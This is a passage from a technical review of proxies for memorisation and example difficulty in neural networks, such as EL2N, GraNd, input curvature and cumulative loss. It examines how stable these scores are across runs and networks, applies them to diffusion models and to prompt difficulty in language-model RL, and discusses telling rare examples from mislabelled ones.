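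A high correlation is easier to explain. At epoch 20, a network has learned the common features but has not yet fitted most of the odd examples. Its output on the odd gull should therefore resemble that of a network that never trained on the gull, which is the second term of the memorisation score. Since the first term is nearly always close to 1, EL2N should roughly track the score. The lack of any correlation in the other comparison is surprising, particularly because another measure of slow learning tracks memorisation closely on the same dataset. Differences in networks and checkpoints could reduce the correlation, but they don't obviously explain its absence.

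Horoi and colleagues used EL2N to study model merging, which combines the weights of several fine-tuned networks into one. They found that long fine-tuning improves the individual networks but makes the merged network worse. Late in fine-tuning, the networks mostly memorise a small fraction of difficult examples, and the merged network forgets most of these.

### The result at initialisation

The most surprising claim in the original paper by Paul and colleagues was that GraNd could identify useful examples before any training. *Does 'Deep Learning on a Data Diet' reproduce?* (Kirsch, 2023) found that it could not. Kirsch had suggested earlier, when one of the original paper's authors gave a talk at his laboratory, that the score might simply reflect the size of the input.

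A linear classifier shows why. Its raw score for label $k$ is $w_k \cdot x$, so the gradient with respect to the weights $w_k$ is $(p_k-y_k)\,x$, and the whole parameter gradient has length

$$\lVert p-y\rVert\,\lVert x\rVert.$$

Before training, a network with ten labels gives each one a probability of roughly 0.1. The error then has length $\sqrt{0.9^2 + 9\times0.1^2} \approx 0.95$ for every picture. GraNd therefore ranks pictures only by $\lVert x\rVert$, the overall size of their pixel values, which does not measure whether a bird is unusual.

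Kirsch found a strong correlation between GraNd at initialisation and input size in three implementations of CIFAR-10 training. In his pruning experiments, neither measure beat random selection, but GraNd at epoch 20 worked about as well as EL2N. GraNd at epoch 20 and EL2N both correlated strongly with forgetting events.

The original result came from a software bug. When Paul and colleagues tried to load checkpoint 0, the untrained network, the Flax library treated the zero as a missing value and loaded the latest checkpoint, so the supposedly untrained networks had been trained. The library's developers fixed the bug in April 2021, but the researchers did not know about it and had not rerun their experiments. They have since corrected the paper, although its discussion still describes the pruning as working "sometimes even at initialization".

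### Curvature without the full matrix

EL2N and GraNd measure how wrong the network is about a picture. Input loss curvature measures how sharply the loss bends when the picture changes slightly. A network needs a narrow spike to fit a mislabelled picture, so that picture should get a high score.

The exact description of this bending is the Hessian matrix $H$, whose entry $H_{ij}$ is the second derivative of the loss with respect to pixel values $x_i$ and $x_j$. For a 32 × 32 colour image it has $3{,}072^2$ entries, or about 9.4 million. Garg, Ravikumar and Roy (2023), in *Memorization Through the Lens of Curvature of Loss Function Around Samples*, avoid calculating them. They choose a random direction $v$ whose entries are each +1 or −1 and compare two input gradients:

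$$Hv \approx \frac{\nabla_x\ell(x+hv) - \nabla_x\ell(x)}{h},$$

where $h$ is a small step. The squared length of $Hv$, averaged over many random directions, equals the sum of the squares of all the entries of $H$. The reason is that the product of two different entries of $v$ is equally likely to be +1 or −1, so the cross terms average out.

A matrix for a picture with two pixels can serve as an example:

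$$H = \begin{pmatrix}3 & 1\\ 1 & -2\end{pmatrix}.$$

The direction $(1,1)$ gives $Hv = (4,-1)$, with a squared length of 17, and $(1,-1)$ gives $(2,3)$, with a squared length of 13. The other two directions are the reverse of these and give the same squared lengths. The average is therefore 15, which matches $3^2+1^2+1^2+(-2)^2$. The trace of $H$, the sum of its diagonal, is only 1 because upward and downward bending partly cancel. Garg and colleagues square the matrix to avoid this cancellation.

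Their score averages the estimate over $T$ epochs and $n$ random directions, leaving out constants that don't affect the ranking:

$$\mathrm{Curv}(x) = \frac{1}{nT}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\big\lVert\nabla_x\ell_t(x+hv_j)-\nabla_x\ell_t(x)\big\rVert^2.$$

Averaging over epochs makes curvature partly a measure of confidence. In a linear classifier with two labels, weights $w$ and a probability $p$ for the recorded label, the squared entries of the Hessian add up to $[p(1-p)]^2\lVert w\rVert^4$. The weights are the same for every picture, so only $p$ can affect the ranking. This sum is more than 600 times higher at $p=0.5$ than at $p=0.99$, so a picture that stays uncertain for many epochs accumulates a high score. In real networks, curvature also varies between pictures for other reasons, but some of the agreement between curvature and memorisation must come from slow learning.

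### What a cosine similarity of 0.82 means

Garg and colleagues compared curvature from one ResNet18 with the scores that Feldman and Zhang published. They report cosine similarities of 0.82 on CIFAR-100 and 0.72 on ImageNet with weight decay, and 0.73 and 0.66 without it. For the most memorised images (the top 5,000 in CIFAR-100 and the top 50,000 in ImageNet), the similarities with weight decay rose to 0.90 and 0.87.

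These cosine similarities are weaker evidence of agreement than correlations of the same size. Cosine similarity multiplies two lists of scores entry by entry, adds up the products and divides by the Euclidean lengths of both lists. Unlike correlation, it doesn't first subtract each list's average, so two lists of positive numbers always have a positive similarity, even if they rank the examples in opposite orders. The lists (1, 2, 3) and (3, 2, 1) have a correlation of −1 but a cosine similarity of 0.71.

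The results for the most memorised images are even harder to interpret, because their memorisation scores are all high. If the top 5,000 scores all lie between 0.5 and 1, a measure that gave every image the same value would have a cosine similarity of at least 0.94 with them, higher than curvature's 0.90.

Garg and colleagues also tested curvature by changing some labels at random, a test that does not have this problem. When 1% of the CIFAR-100 labels were wrong, a mislabelled image had higher curvature than a correctly labelled one 90.9% of the time. With 10% wrong labels, the figure was 84.3%. Curvature therefore helps identify examples that are hard to fit, but this test can't show how well it ranks ordinary images by memorisation.

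Some of the disagreement with Feldman and Zhang's scores comes from duplicated pictures with conflicting labels, such as the same photograph labelled both "girl" and "baby". Without weight decay, such duplicates made up 36 of the 60 highest-curvature images in CIFAR-100 and 45 of the top 100 in ImageNet. Feldman and Zhang's method misses them, which Garg and colleagues attribute to incomplete training and to the way the method leaves out a share of the data at a time.

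A simple calculation supports the second explanation. Suppose a network trained on both copies or neither predicts each label half the time, and a network trained on only one copy predicts that copy's label. If each network is trained on a random 70% of the data, networks trained on the "girl" copy predict "girl" with probability $0.7\times0.5+0.3\times1 = 0.65$, and networks trained without it do so with probability $0.7\times0+0.3\times0.5 = 0.15$. The memorisation score is the difference, 0.5, which is too low to stand out. But the curvature should be very high, because the network either stays uncertain or has to change its prediction between two almost identical images.

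### A bound that grows with the dataset

Ravikumar, Soufleri and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling Privacy, Memorization, and Input Curvature Links*, tried to explain the agreement with a theorem. For a training set $S$ of $m$ examples and a loss between 0 and $L$, they prove that, under certain assumptions and with high probability,

$$|\mathrm{mem}(\mathcal{A},S,i)| \le \frac{1}{L}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Curv}(z_i, S^{\setminus i})\big] + c_1,$$

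$$c_1 = \frac{1}{L}\Big[\tfrac{\rho}{6}\,\mathbb{E}\lVert\alpha\rVert^3 + m\beta + (4m-1)\gamma + 2(m-1)\Delta\Big].$$

The curvature here is that of networks trained without example $i$, $z_i$. The proof assumes the dataset contains another example close to $z_i$, and $\alpha$ is the displacement between them. It then approximates the loss at one example from the slope and curvature at the other. The constant $\rho$ limits how fast the curvature can change.

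A memorisation score cannot exceed 1, so the theorem is informative only if the right-hand side is below 1. Three of the four terms in $c_1$ are multiplied by the size of the dataset. For the 50,000 images of CIFAR-100, each of these terms alone would have to meet a very strict condition to keep the right-hand side below 1.

| Term | What the constant limits | Needed to keep the term below 1 |
|---|---|---|
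| $m\beta/L$ | Change in average loss when one example is removed | $\beta/L < 0.00002$ |
| $(4m-1)\gamma/L$ | Gap between training loss and true loss | $\gamma/L < 0.000005$ |
| $2(m-1)\Delta/L$ | Excess of true loss over the best possible | $\Delta/L < 0.00001$ |

The first condition is conceivable, since removing one picture from 50,000 should barely change the average loss, but the second is not. If we use the gap between training and test error rates as a rough stand-in for $\gamma/L$, a network that fits its training data and gets 24% of new images wrong has a gap of 0.24, which makes the second term about 48,000. Even a fixed classifier that had never seen the data would have a slightly different error rate on the sample than on the whole population. If its true error rate were 24%, the difference would typically be about 0.0019, and the second term would still be about 380.

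At this size, the bound therefore allows any memorisation score for any curvature. *Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models* also notes that the offset grows in proportion to the size of the dataset. Ravikumar and colleagues stress that $c_1$ is the same for every example, and interpret the formula as a linear relationship between memorisation and curvature. But an upper limit with a large constant doesn't imply that memorisation rises with curvature. For example, a picture with zero curvature could have a memorisation score of 1 without violating the theorem.

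The evidence for the linear relationship comes from their experiments. They calculated curvature at the end of training, averaged over 1,000 networks for CIFAR-100 and 100 for ImageNet. They sorted the images into 50 bins by memorisation score, then plotted the average memorisation score in each bin against the highest curvature. The points lie close to a line except at the two ends, especially for ImageNet. Adding a factor for the number of images in each bin improved the fit.

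This plot supports a trend across groups of images, but it's a weak test of the theorem or of curvature as a score for single images. Ravikumar and colleagues fitted the slope and offset to the data rather than using the enormous offset that the theorem implies. They also chose the highest curvature in each bin because the theorem gives an upper bound, but the images most likely to violate that bound are those with the lowest curvature. Also, a bin with thousands of images tends to have a higher maximum than one with a few dozen, even if their typical curvatures are the same.

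The theorem also uses the trace of $H$, while the experiment estimates the sum of its squared entries, and the two are not proportional. In the two-pixel example they are 1 and 15, and doubling every entry of $H$ would make them 2 and 60. The theorem requires networks trained without the picture, but the experiment averages over all the networks, about 70% of which had trained on it.

Another result in the same paper shows what an informative bound looks like. Training is $\epsilon$-differentially private if adding or removing one example changes the probability of any outcome by at most a factor of $e^\epsilon$. The probability of a correct answer without the example is then at least $e^{-\epsilon}$ times the probability with it, so

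$$\mathrm{mem}(\mathcal{A},S,i) \le 1-e^{-\epsilon}.$$

For a given $\epsilon$, the limit on an example's score does not depend on the size of the dataset. With $\epsilon=0.1$, no example can score above 0.095. With $\epsilon=10$, the limit is 0.99995 and has no practical effect, although the scores that Ravikumar and colleagues measured in privately trained networks were well below the limit.

### Adding up the loss

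In a later paper, Ravikumar, Soufleri and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Memorization Estimation*, propose an even simpler substitute, the cumulative sample loss:

$$\mathrm{CSL}(z_i) = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\ell(\theta_t; x_i,y_i).$$

Here $T$ is the number of training steps. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) uses a version that averages the loss recorded at the end of each epoch. Training already computes losses, so storing them from the training batches gives the score with almost no extra computation. Computing every example's loss with the weights from the end of an epoch takes an additional forward pass over the dataset.

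The logistic regression model explains why the sum should be high for rare examples. The margin of a feature shared by $k$ of $n$ examples grows at the rate $(k/n)/(1+e^z)$. The loss that each of those examples accumulates before reaching a margin $z^*$ is therefore

$$\frac{n}{k}\int_0^{z^*}(1+e^z)\ln(1+e^{-z})\,dz.$$

By the time the classifier gives its label a probability of 0.9, an example with a unique feature has accumulated 100 times as much loss as one that shares its feature with 99 others.

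Ravikumar and colleagues report very high cosine similarity between cumulative loss and Feldman and Zhang's scores. As with curvature, high cosine similarity doesn't establish that the two measures rank examples in the same order. Ravikumar and colleagues also prove two inequalities that bound the average memorisation score by the average learning time, and the average learning time by the average cumulative loss. They define learning time unusually, as the first step at which the running average of the squared *input* gradient of the loss falls below a threshold.

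Unlike the curvature bound, these inequalities are not multiplied by the size of the dataset. But they concern averages over groups of examples, so they don't guarantee that a single picture with a high cumulative loss has a high memorisation score. The second inequality also subtracts an offset, which may have to be very large, to bring the cumulative loss into a range comparable with memorisation scores. With a batch size of 128, a 200-epoch run on CIFAR-10 has about 78,000 steps, so an example with an average loss of 0.1 accumulates about 7,800. Here too, measured agreement with memorisation scores is better evidence than the theory.

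### Adding up the confidence

Jiang and colleagues had earlier looked for a substitute for their C-score in the same kind of record. Do, Chandrasekaran and Alabi (2025), in *Efficiently Attacking Memorization Scores*, write this family of measures as

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\phi\big(h_{\theta_t}(x),y\big),$$

where $h_{\theta_t}$ is the network after epoch $t$ and $\phi$ is any number calculated from its output. If $\phi$ is the probability of the recorded label, the result is cumulative confidence. It could also be the highest probability of any label, the entropy of all the probabilities, or simply 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. According to Do and colleagues, Zhao and Triantafillou found a strong rank correlation between such measures and memorisation scores in 2024. The correlation for cumulative confidence should be negative, since the network is confident about easy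 examples sooner.

Cumulative loss and cumulative confidence use the same probabilities, but they can rank two examples differently.

| Probability of the recorded label at four epochs | Total loss | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 7.2 | 0.68 |
| 0.3, 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 | 4.8 | 0.30 |

The first example looks harder by cumulative loss, but the second looks harder by average confidence. The loss has no upper limit, so one very wrong prediction can dominate the sum, while no single epoch can change the average confidence by more than $1/T$. A mislabelled picture may therefore stand out more in the cumulative loss if the network gives its label a very low probability early in training.

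A related measure is the step at which the network learns an example for good. *What is the role of memorization in Continual Learning?* tested this measure on CIFAR-100. It calculated leave-one-out memorisation scores for 150 randomly chosen images and found that Feldman and Zhang's estimates closely tracked them. The learning step closely tracked Feldman and Zhang's estimates. The sample is small, but the test is valuable because few studies make comparisons with actual leave-one-out scores.

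High scores are also easy to produce deliberately. Do and colleagues consider a seller of training data whose price depends on how memorable each picture is. The seller can raise a picture's score by treating it as a matrix and replacing it with its pseudoinverse, a generalised form of the inverse, without knowing how the buyer calculates the score. The attack works on measures taken from a single training run as well as on memorisation scores. A network may have to memorise such a picture, but that doesn't make the picture useful.

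### How much computation each measure saves

For CIFAR-100, Feldman and Zhang trained 4,000 networks, each on 70% of the data, which takes as much computation as 2,800 training runs of 200 epochs on the full dataset.

| Measure | What it needs | Approximate full runs |
|---|---|---|
| Memorisation score | 4,000 networks on random subsets | 2,800 |
| EL2N | Errors at epoch 20 in ten networks | 1 |
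| Curvature, every epoch | 11 input gradients per picture and epoch | 12 |
| Curvature, final epoch only | 11 input gradients per picture | 1.1 |
| Cumulative loss or confidence | Outputs recorded during training | 1 |

EL2N uses ten networks, but each trains for only a tenth of the usual time. The curvature figures assume ten random directions, as in the 2024 paper by Ravikumar and colleagues, plus one gradient at the original picture. Ravikumar and colleagues put the saving from curvature at a factor of about 1,000. By this count, the factor is about 230 for curvature measured every epoch and about 2,500 for curvature measured only at the end. Garg and colleagues measured it every fourth epoch on ImageNet to save time.

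In their 2025 paper, Ravikumar and colleagues estimate that cumulative loss takes about 14 times less computation than curvature and four orders of magnitude less than memorisation scores. The table agrees well with the first estimate but gives a factor of 2,800 for the second. If somebody is going to train the network anyway, cumulative loss needs hardly any extra computation, but curvature still requires additional computation.

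### Curvature in diffusion models

*Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models* tests curvature on models that generate images. Counting the training images such a model copies usually requires generating thousands of pictures and comparing each with the training set. Curvature requires only the model's loss on existing pictures, so it could avoid this work if it correlates with copying.

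The experiments used small diffusion models trained on 128 to 4,096 ImageNet pictures, or on either 128 or 10,240 photographs of faces. To check for copying, the researchers generated 10,000 images from each model and counted an image as memorised if it was much closer to one training picture than to any other. They also tracked the average curvature of the training pictures and of a validation set.

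For the models trained on faces, a gap between average training and validation curvature was a better sign that memorisation had started than a rise in training curvature, which began before the models started to copy. The two averages stayed close until copying began to accelerate, then diverged. This happened with both sizes of training set, although the model trained on 10,240 faces did not begin to memorise until about 100,000 steps.

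The ImageNet models followed a similar pattern. Their validation loss fell throughout training, so it did not reveal memorisation, while validation curvature reached a minimum and then rose. The paper proposes deciding when to stop training from the relative gap between training and validation curvature, $|\text{training}-\text{validation}|/\text{training}$. But on ImageNet this gap peaked when most of the models were already memorising heavily, so stopping at the peak would be too late. The paper acknowledges that finding the onset of memorisation reliably needs a better statistic.

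Curvature was much less informative about individual images. At the start of memorisation, the training images that a model copied had higher curvature than those it did not. Later, when the model reproduced every training image, an image's curvature did not predict how often that image appeared in the generated output.

Copy frequency differs from counterfactual memorisation, so the paper also compared curvature with the effect of leaving images out. The researchers removed the ten most memorised images together and trained new models on the rest, because retraining for each image separately would have taken too long. For each removed image, they subtracted the new model's loss from the full model's loss. A more negative difference means stronger memorisation.

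The paper reports that the curvature of the new models roughly followed this loss difference for most of training. That is weak support for using curvature as a memorisation score, because both quantities fell, and a falling loss difference means that memorisation was rising. Near the end of training, curvature rose while the loss difference continued to fall. The paper treats this as a breakdown of the relationship, although it is the only stage at which curvature and memorisation clearly increased together.

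## How far the scores agree, and how stable they are

Scores from a single training run depend partly on chance. The gull seen from below might rank in the hardest 2% of the dataset after one run and only in the hardest 20% after the next. Kwok and colleagues measured how much examples' rankings change between runs, and how well different scores and different networks agree.

They trained a ResNet-20, a small convolutional network, 40 times on CIFAR-10. In every run they computed eight scores: the average loss, accuracy and margin over training, the number of forgetting events, the point at which the network permanently learns an example, GraNd and EL2N at epoch 20, and VoG. They added two scores that other researchers had published for the same images. The first, ensemble agreement, measures how similar the outputs of several networks are. The second, holdout retraining, measures how much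 a trained network's output changes when it trains further on data without the example.

### Two averages of five runs

Averaging a score over several runs reduces the noise, but large models may take too much compute for more than five or ten runs. Kwok and colleagues compared rankings from two separate sets of five runs. Depending on the score, the median example moved by 3% to 10% of the dataset, which is 1,500 to 5,000 places among CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images. The 95% limits on the movement were 10% to 40%. When they used each average to split the dataset into an easy half and a hard half, 5% to 20% of the examples changed halves, compared with the 50% expected from two random splits.

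The scores of hard examples generally vary more from run to run than those of easy ones. But an easy example can also move far in the ranking, because thousands of others have nearly the same score and a tiny change moves it past many of them. Under every score, most examples ranked inconsistently from run to run.

Researchers usually report stability as a rank correlation, which can make this movement look small. The Spearman rank correlation replaces each score with its place in the ranking and then correlates the places. If example $i$ moves by $d_i$ places between two rankings of $n$ examples, and there are no ties,

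$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}.$$

Suppose five photographs rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 after one run and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 after another. Four have moved by one place, so $\rho = 1 - 24/120 = 0.8$. For a large dataset, the root-mean-square change in rank, as a fraction of the dataset's size, is $\sqrt{(1-\rho)/6}$. This is 13% for a correlation of 0.9 and still 4% for 0.99, or about 2,000 places in CIFAR-10. If the changes in rank are roughly normally distributed, the results for five-run averages correspond to a correlation of about 0.98 for the steadiest score and between 0.75 and 0.87 for the least steady.

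### What the scores have in common

Different scores also agree with each other fairly well. Kwok and colleagues averaged each of their eight scores over all 40 runs and found rank correlations above 0.6 for every pair, including pairs with the two published scores. These correlations are a useful baseline for judging whether one score can substitute for another. For example, the rank correlation of 0.78 between EL2N and the memorisation score is less impressive if scores with quite different formulas often correlate about as well.

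Kwok and colleagues used principal component analysis to find out whether the scores measure one kind of difficulty or several. Each image is a point with ten coordinates, one for each score. If the scores agreed perfectly, all the points would lie on a single line, and an image's position on that line would determine all ten scores. In practice, the points form a cloud around the line. The first principal component is the direction in which the cloud is longest, the second is the longest direction at right angles to the first, and so on. Each component accounts for a share of the total variance in the scores.

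The first component accounted for about 85% of the variance in the ten scores. If all ten scores have the same spread and every pair has the same correlation $r$, the first component's share is $(1+9r)/10$, so 85% implies a typical correlation of about 0.83. Unrelated scores would give 10%. The component weights all ten scores almost equally, so it is close to a plain average. Kwok and colleagues interpret it as a common notion of difficulty.

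VoG, forgetting events, ensemble agreement and holdout retraining also each had a direction largely to themselves, and these four directions together accounted for about 10% of the variation. VoG therefore contains some information that the other scores lack. This information could reflect something about the picture, such as a cluttered background, or just be a side effect of the formula. Principal component analysis can't distinguish between the two.

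Kwok and colleagues suggest that the scores agree strongly enough for people to replace one that takes a lot of computation, such as Feldman and Zhang's memorisation score, with one that takes less. But the ten scores they compared don't include the memorisation score, and every image was in the training set. A memorisation score depends on what networks do with an image they haven't trained on. Kwok and colleagues suspect that difficulty outside the training set would form a second shared direction, so the 85% can't simply be extended to memorisation.

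Combining the scores did not make the ranking steadier, since the first component, used as a score, varied about as much between sets of runs as the individual scores did. Averaging the scores would cancel much of their error if the errors were independent, so the scores probably share most of it. Closely related scores, such as GraNd and EL2N, also agreed better when both came from the same run than when one was averaged over several runs and the other came from a single run. When a network happens to do badly on the gull in one run, several scores rise together, and only more runs can correct for that.

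### Changing the network

Kwok and colleagues then looked for images whose difficulty depends on the type of network. They trained wider and deeper ResNets and several versions of VGG, an older convolutional design, 20 times each. For every image and every pair of networks, they used a $t$-test to check whether the average scores differed by more than the variation between runs would explain. They took the idea from genetics, where researchers test very many gene variants one at a time for a link with a disease.

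With 50,000 tests, about 500 images would pass a threshold of $p < 0.01$ by chance. The standard correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which here gives 0.0000002. With 20 runs of each network, an image passes if its two averages differ by about two run-to-run standard deviations. Many images had significant differences. Switching between ResNet and VGG had a larger effect than making a ResNet deeper, and the number of weights explained little.

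For most scores, a simple classifier using only the scores of the eight most sensitive images could tell ResNet-20 from VGG-16 without error in new runs. With the eight least sensitive images, it did no better than guessing. The sensitive images also looked more difficult by eye, so the scores of the examples that people most want to find often depend on the network.

More reassuringly, Seedat and colleagues found that rankings from LeNet, a small seven-layer network, agreed with rankings from ResNet-18 almost as well as repeated runs of one network agreed with each other. The two results are compatible, because a correlation over the whole dataset mostly reflects the broad division between easy and hard images and can stay high while particular images change rank. Seedat and colleagues also used only three random seeds, so noise between runs could have hidden some of the differences between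 networks. To find which images are hard for a particular network, it is better to calculate the scores with that type of network.

### The claim that VoG barely varies

Agarwal and colleagues describe VoG as very stable. They computed the score for all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images in ten networks with different starting weights and took the standard deviation of each image's ten scores. These standard deviations averaged $3.81\times10^{-9}$, which they call negligible.

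Whether this deviation is negligible depends on the scale of the scores, which the paper does not give. Suppose two images have true scores of $1.0\times10^{-8}$ and $1.2\times10^{-8}$. With that much noise, they would swap places in about a third of the runs, whereas images with scores of 1.0 and 1.2 would never swap. Multiplying every score by a million would also multiply the deviation by a million, without changing the ranking.

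The scores behind this figure were probably tiny. If they had the usual class-normalised spread of about 1, ten separately trained networks would have agreed to within less than the rounding error of single-precision arithmetic, which is hard to believe. In the other stability tests, the average deviation was $9.6\times10^{-6}$ on CIFAR-100 and $1.9\times10^{-5}$ across five CIFAR-10 networks with different batch sizes. The CIFAR-100 deviation is about 2,500 times larger than this figure, although Agarwal and colleagues call the results similar. These numbers could all be small or all be large compared with the differences between images. Dividing each one by the spread of scores across the dataset would show which, as would a rank correlation between runs.

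Agarwal and colleagues also trained five networks and showed that the test error at each level of VoG was similar in all five. This is evidence that VoG separates groups of images reliably, but, like their comparison of checkpoints, it doesn't establish that each group contains the same images every time. For example, a test set of 10,000 images might contain 3,000 hard ones, of which the network gets 20% wrong. If each run put a random 1,000 of those hard images in the top tenth by VoG, the error rate there would be about 20% every time, but two runs would have only about 333 of those 1,000 images in common.

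Independent tests suggest that VoG's rankings are unstable. Kwok and colleagues found that VoG was one of the scores that ranked most examples inconsistently. Seedat and colleagues compared scores across training runs that differed only in their random seed. The steadiest scores were those based on the network's probabilities, margins or losses during training, and one based on distances between representations. They report low correlations for the remaining methods, which include VoG, although they don't single it out. Their networks trained for only 10 or 20 epochs, so a VoG score from late in a long run may be steadier.

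### Different kinds of hardness

The benchmark by Seedat and colleagues also shows why two scores that agree overall can perform differently in practice. It covered more than 14,000 combinations of score, type of hardness, dataset, network, seed and share of altered examples. Wrong labels alone came in several forms. In the simplest, every wrong label was equally likely. In another, some classes were more likely than others to receive a given wrong label. In the most realistic, the error depended on the picture, so that a handwritten 1 became a 7 or a car became a truck.

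Random wrong labels were much easier to detect than these plausible ones. Prototypicality, which measures how far an image's representation lies from the average for its recorded class, did very well on plausible errors. Scores that compare representations, or the network's outputs for an image before and after a small alteration, are also suited to shifted inputs. The broad findings held on chest X-rays whose labels several radiologists had checked. Detection generally worsened as the altered share of the dataset approached half, since exceptions are hard to pick out when they are so common.

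These differences are compatible with the single shared direction that Kwok and colleagues found, because a correlation of 0.83 leaves plenty of room for disagreement at the top of the ranking. If two scores follow a joint normal distribution with that correlation, only about 60% of the images in the top tenth of one are also in the top tenth of the other. In CIFAR-10, about 2,000 of each score's top 5,000 images would be missing from the other's top 5,000, and these could easily be mostly one type of hard example.

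### Whether a particular network memorised something

Some of the variation between runs is a real difference between networks. In *Unintended memorisation of unique features in neural networks*, Hartley and Tsaftaris (2022) placed a five-by-five-pixel letter in the corner of a single training image. Their motivating case was an X-ray from which a hospital had failed to remove the patient's name. After training, they compared the network's responses to other images with the letter added and to the same images with a random patch in its place. A positive score meant that the network was more sensitive to the letter, which it could only have learned from that one training image.

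The effects were modest but detectable. In the strongest CIFAR-10 case, the image's label had an average probability of 72% with the letter and 66% with random patches. Hartley and Tsaftaris then repeated the experiment for 100 images from MNIST and 100 from CIFAR-10, training five networks with different seeds for each image. The same image could have a positive score in one run and a negative one in another. The scores varied far more between training runs than between draws of random patches for the same network, so measurement error can't explain most of the variation between runs.

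Feldman's memorisation score is different, because it measures a whole image's effect on its own label and averages over the training procedure, but this result helps to explain what such an average means. A memorisation score of 0.5 for the gull could mean that half of all networks get it right only because they trained on it. The score gives a probability for the next network, so anyone who wants to know what one finished network has memorised has to test that network.

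### Difficulty labels for language models

A similar problem arises in reinforcement learning for language models, where researchers often label a prompt as hard if the model rarely answers it correctly. In *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?*, Chakma, Sakib and colleagues (2026) re-examined a claim by Chen, He and Zhao that some hard prompts are "unlearnable", meaning that the model occasionally solves them but hardly improves on them with training. They trained a model with half a billion weights on 1,023 mathematics problems, using five random seeds. The model did improve on the supposedly unlearnable prompts, at a little over a third of the rate for the learnable ones.

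The set of prompts was much less certain. In a test with 128 sampled answers per prompt, 292 prompts had a success rate of at most 10%. The published rule keeps only those that earned some reward during training in all five runs, which left 74. Keeping every prompt that earned some reward in at least one run left 228. Applying the rule to each run separately left between 145 and 150. Of the 218 prompts that the published rule removed, the model solved 116 at least once in a 128-answer test.

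Most of the disagreement between runs came from sampling too few answers. Chakma and colleagues measured agreement between two sets of hard prompts as the number of prompts in both sets divided by the number in at least one. With 32 answers per prompt, agreement was 0.75 between separately trained models and 0.80 between two tests of the same model. Two tests of the same model therefore disagreed about 81% as much as tests of separately trained models.

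Small samples do so badly because chance can easily put a prompt on the wrong side of the threshold. With eight answers and a threshold of 10%, a prompt counts as hard only if all eight are wrong. A prompt with a true success rate of 20% has a probability of $0.8^8$, or 17%, of failing all eight times and being wrongly counted as hard. A prompt with a true rate of 5% has a 34% chance of getting at least one answer right and so not being counted as hard. With 128 answers, each of these errors has a probability of about 1% or less. Chakma and colleagues extended this reasoning to the whole dataset by estimating how many prompts lie near the threshold.

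| Answers per prompt | Agreement between two tests | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.63 | predicted |
| 16 | 0.73 | predicted |
| 32 | 0.80 | measured |
| 64 | 0.87 | measured |
| 128 | 0.88 | measured |
| 242 | 0.90 | predicted |
| 2,111 | 0.95 | predicted |

They fixed their predictions for 40 and 64 answers before running those tests, and both results fell within the predicted ranges. The last two rows are less certain because they extend beyond the data used for the fit. The numbers would differ for another model or dataset, especially one with fewer prompts near the threshold.

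The agreement also depended on how the answers were combined. Pooling all 128 answers and applying the threshold once gave an agreement of 0.88. Dividing them into four blocks of 32 and requiring a prompt to be hard in every block gave 0.79. A prompt that passes each block with probability 0.8 passes all four only 41% of the time, so requiring all four changes which prompts qualify. The same should apply to image scores, so it is better to average an image's score over all the runs and apply one cut-off than to require a high score in each run.

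Unstable labels did not necessarily lead to unstable training. One selection rule removed 5.0% of the usable training signal and another removed 27.6%, but the test accuracy of the resulting models differed by less than one percentage point. The experiment could not reliably detect a difference that small, so it does not show that the choice of rule is harmless.

### How many runs to average

Kwok and colleagues do not recommend a number of runs, but a standard formula gives an estimate. If scores from two single runs have a correlation of $r$, and the errors in different runs are independent, two averages of $k$ runs each have a correlation of

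$$r_k = \frac{kr}{1+(k-1)r}.$$

The table assumes $r = 0.8$, which puts the movement after five runs within the range that Kwok and colleagues observed. The last two columns also assume that the scores are normally distributed, with equal noise for every image.

| Runs in each average | Correlation between averages | Root-mean-square movement | Top tenth in common |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.800 | 18% | 56% |
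| 5 | 0.952 | 9% | 78% |
| 10 | 0.976 | 6% | 85% |
| 20 | 0.988 | 5% | 89% |
| 40 | 0.994 | 3% | 92% |

Halving the movement takes about four times as many runs. Scores for hard images are noisier than average, so the real overlap in the top tenth is probably lower than the value in the table. Anyone with two or more runs can measure $r$ for their own score and dataset and use the formula to choose $k$.

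Five runs are probably enough to choose images for a person to inspect, because missing some of the hard images does little harm. They are not enough to establish that a particular image is among the hardest tenth, unless its score is far above the cut-off. Even with 20 runs, about one in nine of the images in the top tenth would change. Averaging over more runs will not correct scores that a data supplier has deliberately distorted.

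A group's average score needs fewer runs than the score of a single image. If the errors for different images were independent, the average score of 100 gulls from one run would be as precise as one gull's score averaged over 100 runs. But similar images probably share some of their error, since a network that is slow to learn the shape of a wing from below will learn all the images that show it slowly in that run. A comparison between gulls and other birds should therefore still use several runs and check that the difference has the same sign in most of them.

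## Telling rare examples from mislabelled ones

Averaging over more runs can establish that the gull seen from below and the aeroplane labelled "bird" are both among the hardest pictures in the bird class, but not which of them has the wrong label. Deleting both loses the gull, while giving both extra weight teaches the network that some aeroplanes are birds. *Metadata Archaeology* (Siddiqui, Rajkumar and colleagues, 2022) notes that training methods that favour high-loss examples get worse quickly with even a little label noise. Several teams have therefore looked for a second measurement that separates rare pictures from mislabelled ones.

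### More data for the uncertain pictures

*A Tale Of Two Long Tails* tests whether more data would help. It calls uncertainty about atypical examples reducible (epistemic) and uncertainty about mislabelled ones irreducible (aleatoric).

The dark speck fits the irreducible kind well. If half of all such specks are swallows and half are aeroplanes, a network with unlimited data should still give each label 50%. The mislabelled aeroplane fits less well, because training on more correctly labelled aeroplanes would raise the probability the network gives to the correct label. In principle, more data should raise the probability of the recorded label for the gull, leave it unchanged for the speck and lower it for the aeroplane.

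New photographs are expensive, so the researchers used data augmentation, which makes extra versions of the existing pictures by randomly flipping and cropping them. For the first three epochs, they augmented every picture. From the fourth epoch on, they augmented only the 20% whose recorded labels had the lowest probabilities at that point.

They tested this on altered versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, in which 20% of the pictures had shuffled labels, 20% were atypical and 60% were typical. In one version, the atypical pictures were those with the lowest C-scores. In the other, they were pictures that appeared once while typical ones appeared twice, which is a mild kind of rarity.

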